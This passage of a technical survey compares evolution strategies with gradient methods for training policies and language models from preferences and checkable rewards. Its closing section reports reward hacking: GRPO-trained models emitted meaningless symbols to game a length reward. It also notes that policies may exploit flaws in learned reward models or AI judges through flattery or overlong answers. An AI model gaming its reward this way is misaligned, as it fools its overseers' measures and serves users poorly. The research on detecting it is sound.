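Some evolution strategies, such as CMA-ES, use only the ranking of policy variants, so they make the same update whether four variants score 1, 2, 3 and 6 or 1, 2, 3 and 600. A judge who can rank the variants can therefore replace the reward model. But the judge sees only individual attempts, and a poor policy can get lucky on one. Each new generation also needs new judgments.

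### Early work kept a learned score

One of the first methods of preference-based reinforcement learning used evolution but did not choose policies by comparisons alone. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) trained simulated robots controlled by small neural networks with 121 weights. The robot demonstrated one policy at a time, and an expert ranked it against earlier ones. From these rankings the program learned a score based on how much time the robot spent in different situations, which it recognised from the robot's sensor and motor readings. An evolution strategy then generated seven variants at a time and kept the one with the highest learned score plus a bonus for unfamiliar behaviour. After five or ten rounds, the robot demonstrated the winner to the expert.

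In experiments, a robot in a maze needed 140 demonstrations on average to reach the end when evolution used the expert's preferences directly, and 39 when it used the learned score. With two robots that had to explore together, the learned score reduced the number of demonstrations about tenfold. A program supplied the expert's preferences in both tests. Learning the score directly from the 121 weights did not reduce the number, probably because a small change in a weight can completely change what the robot does.

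*APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) improved the choice of the next demonstration. The program considers the scores that fit the rankings so far and searches for the policy that looks most promising when compared with the current best. The paper doesn't name the optimiser used for this search. CMA-ES appears only as a rival method, and it never matched APRIL on either test problem. APRIL needed about 15 rankings to match a method that starts from an expert's demonstration.

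The group later tried a real robot with a human judge. In *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag report that the robot learned to drive up to another robot after about six answers. The task was small, with 16 hand-defined states and five actions. In one of the five runs, the judge gave a wrong answer, which misled the robot for one round. This method also learned a score, and it used no evolution.

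### A race between policies

Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues (2014), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, removed the learned score. They count policy A as better than policy B if an attempt by A is more likely to win a comparison with an attempt by B than to lose it. This relation can go in circles, so they rank policies by how many of the others each one beats. In their main experiment, CMA-ES proposed seven policies per generation and kept three. A race decided which three:

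1. Every policy whose place is still in doubt makes one more attempt.
2. The judge compares each of A's attempts with each of B's. After $n$ attempts by each policy, there are $n^2$ comparisons, and the share that A wins is its estimated win rate. If the judge can't rank two attempts, each policy gets half a win.
3. The program puts a margin of error around the win rate:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n} \ln \frac{2K^2 n_{\max}}{\delta}}$$

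4. If the whole range lies above 50%, A has beaten B. If it lies below 50%, B has beaten A.
5. The program keeps a policy once its place in the top three is certain, and drops it once that place is out of reach. It stops comparing pairs that it has settled or that no longer matter.
6. The race ends when no pair is left in doubt or the policies reach the limit on attempts.

Here $K$ is the number of policies, $n_{\max}$ is the limit on attempts per policy, and $\delta$ is the accepted risk of a wrong selection. The margin depends on $n$ rather than $n^2$ because all the comparisons reuse the same few attempts.

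With seven policies, a limit of 100 attempts and a 20% risk, a policy that wins 80% of its comparisons with another can be judged better after 60 attempts by each, or 3,600 comparisons. If it wins only 60%, the judgement would take 540 attempts by each, far beyond the limit. Busa-Fekete and colleagues used several refinements that reduce the number of attempts needed, but closely matched policies still take many attempts to separate.

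The first test of the race used artificial data, and the task was to find the best five of ten options. The basic version needed fewer samples than a standard race based on average scores, and in most cases it was at least as accurate.

The second test was a simulated cancer treatment in which the policy set a drug dose each month for six months. A program judged the outcomes. It preferred survival to death, and it preferred one surviving patient's treatment to another's only if neither the final tumour size nor the worst toxicity was higher. Each training run used 10,000 simulated treatments. In a version of the task with a lower risk of death, this method and another preference-based one kept more patients alive than all their rivals, including those trained on a numerical reward. Yet they scored no better on that reward than a constant or random dose. The reward counted a death as −60,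 an arbitrary value that evidently did not reflect the purpose of the treatment.

There are many more comparisons than treatments. If each of the seven policies is used for $n$ treatments, there are $7n$ treatments and up to $21n^2$ comparisons. The limit on $n$ varied between 3 and 100 during training, so 10,000 treatments could involve between 90,000 and 3 million comparisons. That is too many for a person to make, though a program can. Busa-Fekete and colleagues suggest training a model to answer some of them, which would bring back something like a reward model.

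### Picking parents and ranking variants

In interactive evolution, a person chooses which candidates reproduce. Richard Dawkins's Biomorph program, from 1986, drew a branching figure and several slightly mutated copies. The user picked one, which became the parent of the next set. Others have since evolved images and sounds in this way. The user doesn't have to define a goal or even have one at the start, but the search can continue only as long as the user is willing to keep choosing.

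Picking a single parent also discards most of what the user noticed about the others. In *Zeroth-Order Optimization Meets Human Feedback*, Tang, Rybin and Chang (2023) instead ask the user for a ranking and use every pairwise comparison it implies. For each pair, the program subtracts the loser's noise from the winner's, then it steps in the direction of the average difference. A full ranking of five variants implies ten comparisons, which give the variants' noise weights of 0.4, 0.2, 0, −0.2 and −0.4, from best to worst. The result is an ES update with ranks in place of scores. If the user names only the best variant, its noise gets a weight of 1 and each other variant's noise gets −0.25.

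On simple mathematical functions, fully ranking ten variants worked better than picking the best of 100. This is plausible because a ranking of ten has 3.6 million possible outcomes, while a pick from 100 has only 100. On three simulated robot tasks, where a program ranked five attempts at a time, the method clearly beat CMA-ES and did about as well as a similar method that received the exact rewards.

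Tang and colleagues also ranked pictures by hand to improve the output of the image generator Stable Diffusion. They adjusted the random noise from which it starts, and the chosen pictures had more convincing hands and eyes. In theory, smaller changes to the noise give a more accurate search direction, but they have to be large enough for a person to see the difference between pictures. The judge can also choose the length of each step by comparing the current picture with the results of several possible steps. If the judge prefers the current picture, the search has stopped making progress.

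### Voting on a direction

The method of Tang and colleagues comes with a proof of convergence, but the proof assumes a judge who never makes mistakes. Sign-SZPO, which Zhang and Ying published in 2026, allows for unreliable judges. Each update takes four steps:

1. The program draws a random vector $v$, with one number for each parameter, and builds a second policy with parameters $\theta + \mu v$.
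2. Both policies produce $N$ batches of attempts, and the judge compares the batches in pairs.
3. The program counts which policy won more often.
4. If the second policy won, the parameters move a short way along $v$. If it lost, they move the same distance in the opposite direction.

A defeat is therefore as useful as a victory.

Sign-SZPO works even when the link function is unknown. It assumes only that a larger difference in reward makes the better batch more likely to be preferred, and that two batches with equal reward are equally likely to be preferred. Any link function with these properties gives the better batch more than half of the votes on average, so the majority tends to favour it.

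Its predecessor, ZPG, does need the link function. In Zhang and Ying's *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024), several people vote on each pair of attempts, and the program uses the link function to convert their votes into a difference in reward. This difference sets both the length and the direction of the step. If 95 out of 100 people prefer the second policy's attempt, the logistic function implies a difference of 2.94. If the true link function is a straight line with the same slope at zero, the difference is only 1.8, so the step has the right direction but is 1.6 times as long as it should be.

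#### What the proofs promise

Zhang and Ying prove that Sign-SZPO approaches a point where the gradient is zero, though the policy there may not be the best one. Their bound on the remaining gradient has three parts. Making four times as many updates halves the first. The second arises because chance can decide a majority vote when there are few pairs of batches, and halving it takes 16 times as many pairs. The third reflects differences that the judge can't detect, and it shrinks as the batches get larger. All three grow with the square root of the number of parameters.

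Batches matter because the policy that wins most comparisons of single attempts may not have the higher average reward. Suppose one policy always earns 3, while another earns 10 in 40% of attempts and nothing in the rest. The second has the higher average, 4, but a judge who compares single attempts will prefer the first 60% of the time. If the judge compares averages over 100 attempts, the second wins more than 97% of the time. Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may be unable to judge large batches accurately.

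These guarantees are a poor guide to how many votes a real run needs. For ZPG, one term in the limit is the number of parameters squared, divided by the square root of the number of votes per pair. With 6,000 parameters, and ignoring constants, bringing that term below 1 would take more than $10^{15}$ votes on each pair, whereas about a hundred were enough in experiments.

#### Results on two robots

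Zhang and Ying trained the Half-Cheetah and the Hopper for 1,000 updates, comparing one pair of full attempts per update. A total of 101 simulated judges voted on each pair. All the policies began as imitations of an expert, and the table shows their average final return over 50 runs:

| Method | Half-Cheetah, logistic judges | Half-Cheetah, linear judges | Hopper, logistic judges | Hopper, linear judges |
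|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Keep the preferred variant | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Reward model and PPO | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |

ZPG did slightly better than Sign-SZPO when its assumption about the judges was right, and worse when it was wrong. The gap between these two methods and the rest is less informative, because the methods differed in other ways. Sign-SZPO and ZPG used AdamW, an optimiser that combines directions from many updates, while the method that keeps the preferred variant had no equivalent. The reward model learned from attempts collected before PPO began, and the policy then exploited the model's errors, as in the Pong run with frozen feedback. The 2017 experiments, which kept collecting new comparisons during training, show that a reward model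 can do much better on both robots.

*ComPO* (Chen et al., 2025) applies a related idea to language models. The method adds noise to a model's parameters and checks whether the preferred response in an existing pair has become more probable and the rejected one less probable. This needs no new votes because the dataset already records which response is better. The method is meant for pairs whose two responses have almost equal probability under the model, since training on these pairs with DPO can lower the probability of the preferred response. Using it on such pairs improved the results of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on common chat benchmarks.

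### Searching over code and text

All these methods add numerical noise to parameters, which is impossible with a computer program or a paragraph. A language model can instead propose changes, and comparisons can determine which ones to keep.

*REvolve* (Hazra et al., 2024) evolves the code of a reward function. A language model writes several versions, and ordinary reinforcement learning trains a policy on each. People watch videos of the policies in pairs, and their choices give each version an Elo rating, as in chess. The language model then changes and combines the highest-rated versions. The tests covered driving, a walking humanoid and a robot hand. Unlike a neural reward model, the resulting reward function is code that people can read and correct by hand. Each candidate needs a complete training run, so human judgment may account for only a small part of the resources used.

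*Feedback Descent* (2025), by Lee, Boen and Finn, works on prompts, code and descriptions of molecules. A judge compares each new version with the best one so far and explains the choice in words, which a language model uses to write the next version. These explanations can identify what was wrong with a change, such as an introduction that was too long, which a vote alone cannot do. In a drug design test, the method found molecules that scored above the 99.9th percentile of a database of more than 260,000 compounds, for six target proteins. A docking program calculated those scores, so the result is evidence about the search and not about human preferences.

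### The cost of doing without a reward model

A reward model trained on the same comparisons can score millions of new attempts, whereas the voting methods use each comparison for one update and then discard it. But they have no learned reward that can go out of date, because the judge always sees the policy's current behaviour.

The robot experiment above used 101,000 votes, 101 for each of 1,000 updates, to train a policy with about 6,000 parameters that had already learned from an expert. The 2017 robots started from random parameters and used 700 labels per task. At four seconds per vote, the 101,000 votes would take 112 hours, and the real time would be longer because the judges compared whole attempts of up to 1,000 steps instead of short clips.

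Many of these comparisons are needed because the simulated judges are unreliable. On the Half-Cheetah, a logistic judge picked an attempt that was better by 100 points only 57% of the time, while a majority of 101 such judges would be right about 93% of the time. An expert who could reliably see the difference would need only 1,000 comparisons, close to the 2017 figure, but would have to tell apart two policies that behave almost identically.

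Suppose an evolution strategy trains a language model over 500 updates with 30 variants each, and a judge compares every variant with the current model on 100 prompts. That is 1.5 million comparisons. At one minute each, they would take people 25,000 hours and cost about $180,000 at the wage used in the 2017 estimate. If an AI judge reads 1,500 tokens per comparison at $1 per million tokens, they would cost about $2,250.

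An AI judge therefore makes such a run affordable, provided that it can detect the small differences between variants and that people would agree with its choices. Agreement on ordinary pairs of responses is weak evidence of this, because those pairs usually differ much more than the variants do. The search can also exploit the judge's mistakes, just as it can exploit a reward model's. When Tang and colleagues replaced their own rankings with scores from CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a text, some of the resulting pictures were worse than the starting ones. Developers who use an AI judge should have people compare the current policy with an earlier one at regular intervals, which takes a few hundred judgments instead of a million.

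## Gradient training and evolution compared on the same tasks

Most direct comparisons of evolution strategies and gradient training on language models use mathematics problems and puzzles, where a program can check the answer. Two projects instead used rewards based on preferences, so they come closest to learning from human comparisons.

### ESSA and GRPO with learned rewards

Korotyshova and colleagues trained ESSA and GRPO from the same fine-tuned model on HelpSteer2, a public set of prompts with responses rated for helpfulness. The policy was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and a reward model called ArmoRM scored its responses. Both methods improved on the starting model, but GRPO changed it more:

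| | Starting model | ESSA | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the generated text | 0.642 | 0.735 | 1.973 |
| Share of word pairs that are distinct | 0.201 | 0.613 | 0.733 |
| Change in the adapter, relative to its size after fine-tuning | – | 2.40 | 4.23 |
| Increase in response length | – | 19% | 15% |

GRPO tripled the policy's entropy, which is higher when the policy spreads probability more evenly over possible next tokens, while ESSA hardly changed it. The difference may be due to ESSA's small search space, since GRPO could change every number in the LoRA matrices. Responses grew slightly longer with ESSA than with GRPO, so if ArmoRM favours long answers, training without gradients did not protect against that bias.

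The other test used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of comparisons on helpfulness and safety. The policy was a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, and the reward model was built on DeBERTa. ESSA reached a higher learned reward than GRPO. GPT-4o, which played no part in the training, then compared the two policies' answers to new prompts. It preferred ESSA's answer in 12% of cases and GRPO's in another 12%, and called the other 76% ties.

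ESSA's higher reward therefore made no detectable difference in GPT-4o's judgments. The gain may have been too small to matter, or it may have come from errors in the reward model. A DeBERTa reward model also did badly in Oh and colleagues' experiments, described earlier. Neither ESSA test used human judges.

### EvoPref and the claim of more varied results

In *EvoPref*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue that evolution finds more varied ways of meeting people's preferences than gradient descent does. Their method evolves a population of 32 LoRA adapters for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Each adapter gets separate scores for helpfulness from a DeBERTa reward model, for harmlessness from the safety classifier Llama Guard, and for honesty from 100 TruthfulQA questions.

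NSGA-II, an established genetic algorithm, selects the parents. One adapter beats another only if it is at least as good on all three scores and better on at least one. Among unbeaten adapters, NSGA-II gives priority to those whose scores differ more from their neighbours', a rule called crowding distance. New adapters come from adding noise to a parent and sometimes from averaging two parents. An archive divides the space of possible scores into 1,000 cells and keeps one good adapter per cell. After 50 generations, the archive held an average of 187 adapters.

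Guo and colleagues ran each method 30 times with 48 GPU-hours per run. Their main measure, coverage, is the share of 50 groups of prompts on which accuracy exceeds 60%. They also measured collapse, the share of prompts that get responses close to a fixed template. The table includes ORPO, a direct preference method that needs no reference policy, and versions of EvoPref with a part removed:

| Method | Coverage | Collapse |
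|---|---|---|
| DPO | 67.1% | 23.3% |
| Random search | 68.8% | – |
| ORPO | 70.0% | 20.6% |
| EvoPref without crowding distance | 70.0% | – |
| EvoPref without the archive | 71.2% | – |
| CMA-ES on a weighted sum of the three scores | 72.5% | 18.1% |
| EvoPref | 82.5% | 11.0% |

These results don't support a general claim about evolution. DPO and ORPO each produced one model, whereas EvoPref produced an archive of 187 adapters. If a group of prompts counts as covered when any adapter handles it well, the archive has far more chances to cover it than a single model. Random search, which doesn't use the results of earlier trials, had higher coverage than DPO. EvoPref without crowding distance was still an evolutionary algorithm, but its coverage matched ORPO's. The explicit pressure towards variety therefore seems to matter more than the absence of gradients.

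A fairer test would compare the archive with a set of gradient-trained models that weight the three aims differently. Guo and colleagues describe one such method, rewarded soups, but did not include it in their comparison. Their theoretical argument also contains an error. It predicts coverage of at least $1 - e^{-\mu T/(g^3 c)}$, where $\mu$ is the population size, $T$ the number of generations, $g^3$ the number of archive cells and $c$ about 4. With their values of 32, 50 and 1,000, this gives 33%. They state 80% and treat its match with the measured coverage as support for the argument.

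EvoPref was close to ORPO in quality, scoring 75.5% against 75.0% on the preference benchmark RewardBench. Its lead on safety (91.2% to 89.7%) is hard to interpret because Llama Guard scored safety in both training and testing. The honesty test also overlapped with training, since it included the 100 questions used there. Guo and colleagues used no human raters and did not compare EvoPref with PPO or GRPO.

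### Tasks with checkable answers

Most of the evidence comes from tasks where a program checks the answer. These rewards don't involve human preferences, so the results show how gradient training and evolution compare at optimising a policy, but not how errors in a learned reward affect them.

Such comparisons are not new. In 2017 Salimans and colleagues found ES comparable with reinforcement learning on simulated robots and games, with networks far smaller than today's language models. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied full-parameter ES with 30 variants to Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle described earlier. They gave every method the same number of scored responses. The latest version of their paper adds stronger gradient baselines, and the table gives the better result where they tried several versions of GRPO:

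| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 13.0% | 13.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 0.7% | 14.2% | 27.8% | 31.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 10.0% | 20.1% | 37.8% | 43.8% | 60.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 31.2% | 55.1% | 57.0% | 57.5% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.4% | 11.2% | 14.9% | 13.9% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 3.2% | 35.3% | 42.5% | 47.8% | 51.6% |
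| Llama 3.1, 8B | 8.1% | 42.8% | 51.3% | 50.2% | 61.2% |

ES did best with every model. But on the smallest, GRPO reached at most 0.5% in one software implementation and 13.0% in another, so much of ES's apparent lead over the first implementation came from the software.

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used Qiu and colleagues' ES code and found the opposite ranking. They trained two small models on Countdown and three sets of mathematics problems, and GRPO did better than ES in seven of the eight comparisons. Most gaps were 3 to 4 percentage points, but with Llama 3.2 on Countdown, GRPO reached 37.6% and ES only 15.2%. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 56.4% on Countdown with GRPO, twice the best GRPO result that Qiu and colleagues report for it. Abdi and colleagues report the best validation accuracy during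 training, which tends to be higher than a final test result, but this is unlikely to explain a twofold difference.

A third team, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), found in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* that the methods performed about equally well. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model separately on Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension. After 100 iterations, ES was ahead of GRPO on three tasks but well behind on chemistry, at 68.1% against 74.9%. After 300 iterations, ES was ahead on all four, by 1.5 to 5.2 points.

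Qiu and colleagues compared their ES policies on competition mathematics against published models that other groups had trained with PPO, GRPO or Dr. GRPO. On MATH500, the starting model scored 53.0%, the gradient-trained models scored 78.0% to 80.6%, and three ES checkpoints scored 76.6% to 80.6%. The comparison is demanding because the developers of the gradient-trained models had tuned them for mathematics.

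#### Adapters against full weights

Korotyshova and colleagues compared ESSA with the widest range of gradient methods. They tested school mathematics (GSM8K) with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and precise instructions (IFEval) with Llama 3.1, averaging five runs:

| Method | What it trains | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 72.3% | 45.1% |
| Online DPO | LoRA matrices | 81.8% | 55.9% |
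| PPO | LoRA matrices | 79.1% | 55.9% |
| GRPO | LoRA matrices | 82.3% | 48.3% |
| ESSA | 2,000 to 4,000 singular values | 86.7% | 55.5% |
| GRPO | All weights | 87.0% | 69.2% |

ESSA beat the other adapter methods on GSM8K and roughly matched online DPO and PPO on IFEval. Full-parameter GRPO, which started from the original model without the preliminary fine-tuning, matched ESSA on GSM8K and scored nearly 14 points higher on IFEval. ESSA's lead over adapter-based GRPO is therefore not a reason for a team that can train all the weights to abandon gradient training.

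ESSA's lead on GSM8K also depends on the set-up. In another comparison, with smaller adapters and almost the same number of responses for both methods, ESSA scored 85.3% and GRPO 84.7%, a difference well within the variation between runs. On six harder sets of mathematics problems, ESSA averaged 44.0% and GRPO 42.5% with a 32-billion-parameter model, and 44.7% and 44.5% respectively with a 72-billion-parameter model.

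However, gradient training did poorly in ESSA's search space. When Korotyshova and colleagues used GRPO to train only the singular values, it scored at most 51.0% on MATH500, even after they searched over nine learning rates, while ESSA scored 72.3%. They don't claim to know why GRPO did worse.

#### Unequal conditions

None of these comparisons changes only the optimiser. The main differences are:

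| Difference | Where it occurs | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning effort | Qiu and colleagues used one setting for all ES runs on Countdown. They searched four settings for the weaker gradient baselines and used a library's standard settings for the stronger ones | Shows that ES needs little tuning, but may understate the best GRPO result |
| KL penalty | Hoy and colleagues switched it off for GRPO | Leaves GRPO freer to gain reward, and freer to forget |
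| Trained weights | Korotyshova and colleagues mostly compared ESSA with gradient methods restricted to adapters | Favours ESSA where a task needs larger changes |
| Number of responses | ESSA used more than GRPO in several comparisons | Favours ESSA on accuracy |
| Choice of tokens | In Qiu and colleagues' ES runs, variants always wrote their most probable token, while GRPO sampled | Lets GRPO stumble on odd responses that ES never tries |
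| Training data | Abdi and colleagues and Hoy and colleagues used only 200 examples per task | Makes overfitting more likely for both |

Given how much GRPO's results vary between teams, a lead of a few points for either method on one benchmark is weak evidence.

### Time and samples

ESSA's best efficiency result is that, on 128 GPUs, it brought a 32-billion-parameter model to 83.5% accuracy on MATH500 about 7.8 times faster than GRPO. Going from 16 GPUs to 128 cut ESSA's time roughly tenfold, but GRPO's only 2.6-fold.

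The step times given earlier explain only part of the time saved, since an ESSA step was only about a third shorter than a GRPO step. If those times are typical of the whole run, ESSA also needed only about a fifth as many steps. With eight times as many responses per step, it would have needed about 1.6 times as many responses in total. That increase is modest relative to the time saved, although the caveat about GRPO's batch size applies here too.

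On IFEval the price was much higher, at more than 14 times as many scored responses as GRPO.

Whether extra responses are worthwhile depends on how much computation each one takes. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) treats 32 ES responses as equal in computation to 8 GRPO responses. The ratio follows from a common rule of thumb that if a forward pass over a response takes 2 units of computation, a training pass, which runs forwards and backwards, takes 6. ES needs only the first, so it uses 2 units per response, while GRPO needs both and uses 8.

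A learned reward reduces ES's computational advantage per response over GRPO. If the reward model is as large as the policy, scoring adds 2 units of computation to each response. ES then uses 4 units per response and GRPO uses 10, so ES can generate and score only 2.5 times as many responses with the same computation. If people scored the responses, their time would cost far more than the computation, and the method that needs fewer scored responses would almost always be cheaper.

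### Forgetting and the random walk

Two policies with the same accuracy on a new task may have lost different amounts of accuracy on other tasks. Abdi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown with ES and with GRPO, and tested it during training on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to an everyday description. With ES, Countdown accuracy stopped improving after about 200 iterations, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its best. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. After 500 iterations, ES had moved the weights about a thousand times as far from the starting model as GRPO had.

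Hoy and colleagues trained their model on the four tasks one after another, with 100 ES iterations for each. After each task they tested general knowledge with MMLU and precise instructions with IFEval:

| | ES | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Distance moved after the first task | 87.3 | 1.00 |
| Distance moved after the fourth task | 173.0 | 1.84 |
| Change in MMLU | −3.7 points | +0.8 points |
| Change in IFEval | +2.2 points | −1.3 points |

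ES moved the weights 87 to 107 times as far as GRPO did. Training with ES reduced general knowledge but improved instruction following, which got slightly worse with GRPO. Forgetting was clearer in a second model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. Its accuracy on Countdown was about 37% after training on that task with either method. After training on three more tasks, its Countdown accuracy had fallen to 20.3% with ES and risen to 40.3% with GRPO, though this was a single run.

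#### Why ES moves so far

Hoy and colleagues explain the distance as a random walk. In the many directions that hardly affect the reward, the scores carry no information about the noise, so an update is just an average of $N$ random numbers multiplied by the step size $\alpha$. These small random steps never cancel completely. After $T$ updates of $d$ parameters, the expected squared distance is

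$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \theta_T - \theta_0 \rVert^2 = \frac{\alpha^2\, T\, d}{N}.$$

In the experiment, $\alpha$ was 0.00075, $N$ was 30, and the model had about 4 billion parameters. For 100 updates the formula gives a distance of 86.6, and the measured distance was 87.3. For 400 updates it gives 173.2, and the measured distance was 173.0. ES would therefore have produced almost all of this movement even with meaningless rewards. The movement that comes from learning the task is too small to affect the total noticeably.

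The walk's distance of 87, spread over 4 billion parameters, is a typical change of only 0.0014 per parameter, about the size of the noise in a single variant. The ES and GRPO policies are far apart in weight space, but when Hoy and colleagues mixed the two sets of weights in various proportions, the mixtures kept roughly the accuracy of the originals.

Models pushed far enough in a random direction left the flat region and lost general ability, and the ES update direction behaved much like a random one. This fits the finding that 300 iterations per task gave the best accuracy on single tasks but hurt performance on earlier tasks when the model was trained on them in sequence.

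How far the weights move is a poor measure of how much the model's output changes. After training on Countdown, the KL divergence from the starting model on that task was lower for ES (0.21) than for GRPO (0.38). But ES changed the model's output more on other tasks. For example, training on mathematics shifted its answers in chemistry by 0.62 with ES and 0.01 with GRPO. These shifts varied widely between random seeds.

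#### Drift or overfitting?

Ba and colleagues dispute that large weight changes cause forgetting. They found that the largest changes account for ES's gains on the task, while most other changes contribute little. The model largely kept its general abilities under training settings they consider suitable. They attribute the earlier forgetting to overfitting on small training sets.

Both explanations fit the losses that Abdi et al. and Hoy et al. observed, since their runs combined large drift with only 200 training examples per task. Overfitting alone doesn't explain why random directions did similar damage. GRPO forgot less after training on the same 200 examples, so if overfitting is the cause, ES must be more prone to it.

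An experiment could distinguish the two possible causes of forgetting by keeping the 200 examples and increasing the number of variants from 30 to 120. According to the formula, this would halve the distance the weights move at random, while the expected progress on the task would stay about the same. If forgetting also decreased, drift would be the likelier cause. Training fewer parameters should also reduce drift, so the random walk is much less of a concern for ESSA than for full-parameter ES.

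### Solution coverage

A policy that usually gives the right answer may still be unable to solve problems that a less accurate policy occasionally solves. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Suppose one policy always solves the first of two problems and never the second, so its average pass@k is 50% for any $k$. Another policy solves the first problem 60% of the time and the second 20%, so its average is 40% with one attempt but almost 99% with 16.

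*Beyond the Best Guess* compared ES with reinforcement learning on models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On GSM8K, ES usually caught up with reinforcement learning at two attempts per problem and did better with more. With enough attempts, even the Qwen 2.5 models before fine-tuning outperformed the versions trained by reinforcement learning, but not those trained with ES. For the larger models, the researchers compared their ES policies with published checkpoints, so the training recipes differed as well as the optimisers. Some of the researchers also worked on *Evolution Strategies at Scale*.

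Ba and colleagues, a separate team, found the same pattern at equal computation. GRPO gained more accuracy on the first attempt, while ES had higher average pass@16 and pass@32. After training on GSM8K, GRPO fell below the starting model on both measures in 15 of 18 comparisons. On a separate science test, the entropy of GRPO's output dropped sharply during training as it concentrated its probability on fewer answers, while the entropy of ES's output hardly changed.

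The theoretical explanation starts from the differences among ES variants. If one variant solves a problem 90% of the time and another 10%, and each makes one attempt, at least one succeeds 91% of the time. With two attempts by a policy that solves it 50% of the time, at least one succeeds only 75% of the time. But training discards the variants and keeps one central policy. The proof gives conditions under which the central policy inherits some of the advantage over its predecessor, though it doesn't prove that ES will beat GRPO.

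The results from ESSA fit the pattern less well. With the 32-billion-parameter model, ESSA had higher average accuracy than GRPO, but both scored 60.2% at eight attempts. On HelpSteer2, GRPO raised the entropy instead of lowering it. GRPO's narrowing therefore depends on the reward and the training settings.

Coverage is most useful when something, such as a proof checker, can pick out the correct answer. First-attempt accuracy matters more for a chatbot that shows the user one response. Ba and colleagues also tried training with one method and then the other, to combine GRPO's first-attempt accuracy with ES's coverage. On a conference poster, Qiu and colleagues similarly suggest using ES to explore and reinforcement learning to exploit what ES finds.

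### Does ES exploit the reward less?

Qiu and colleagues claim that ES is less prone to reward hacking. Their evidence is an experiment in which they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to give shorter answers. The reward was

$$R = -\,\big|\,\text{length of the response} - \text{length of the shortest correct answer}\,\big|,$$

measured in characters. It took no account of whether the response was right. The training set had two prompts, a sum (3 + 5) and a question about whether penguins can fly. For the sum, any single character earned the full reward.

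They repeated each run four times and tested the policies on other prompts. The table shows some of the results, with rewards rescaled so that 1 is the maximum:

| Method | Reward | KL divergence | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.86 | Yes |
| GRPO, penalty 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.35 | Yes |
| GRPO, penalty 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.59 | No |
| ES, noise 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.27 | No |
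| ES, noise 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.81 | No |

With little or no penalty, models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. Models trained with ES had no penalty and still answered in words. Their rewards were also much more consistent from run to run.

The experiment covered only one model, two training prompts and a handwritten reward, and a slightly larger penalty was enough to stop GRPO's hacking. The policies were also far from the maximum reward. A rescaled reward of 0.889 means that responses missed the target length by about 220 characters on average, so ES could still improve without hacking. We don't know how it would behave once only hacking could raise the reward. The way each method chooses tokens also affects the comparison. GRPO samples, so it occasionally writes a strange symbol, gets a high reward and learns to repeat it, while an ES variant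 that always writes its most probable token will rarely try one.

#### The smoothing argument

Qiu and colleagues' main explanation is that ES optimises the average reward of many policies with slightly different parameters, so it avoids tricks that stop working when the parameters change slightly. Suppose an honest policy and all its variants earn 1, while the variants of a second policy earn 2 if they perform a trick and 0 if they don't. If 20% of the second policy's variants perform the trick, their average is 0.4 and ES favours the honest policy, but if 80% do, the average is 1.6 and ES favours the trick.

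The argument therefore applies only to fragile tricks, and many tricks that exploit errors in a learned reward are probably robust. If a reward model overrates long answers, variants that write 900, 1,000 or 1,100 words all score well, and averaging over them doesn't remove the error. Flattery is also likely to survive small changes to the parameters.

A more basic objection is that ES follows, on average, the gradient of a smoothed reward, and when the noise is small and the reward changes smoothly, this gradient points in nearly the same direction as the one a policy gradient estimates. Both methods climb the same learned reward, so if its highest point is in the wrong place, both will move towards it. Policy gradients also do some smoothing, because they average over sampled responses. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this and say that direct evidence for their explanation is still missing.

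ES may still exploit a reward more slowly, or stay closer to the starting model's behaviour at the same reward, as it did in the conciseness experiment, but neither would prevent exploitation altogether. A convincing test would train both methods against the same learned reward and track an independent "gold" score, as Gao and colleagues did for PPO. The nearest existing test is ESSA's run on HH-RLHF, where the independent judge did not prefer the model with the higher learned reward.
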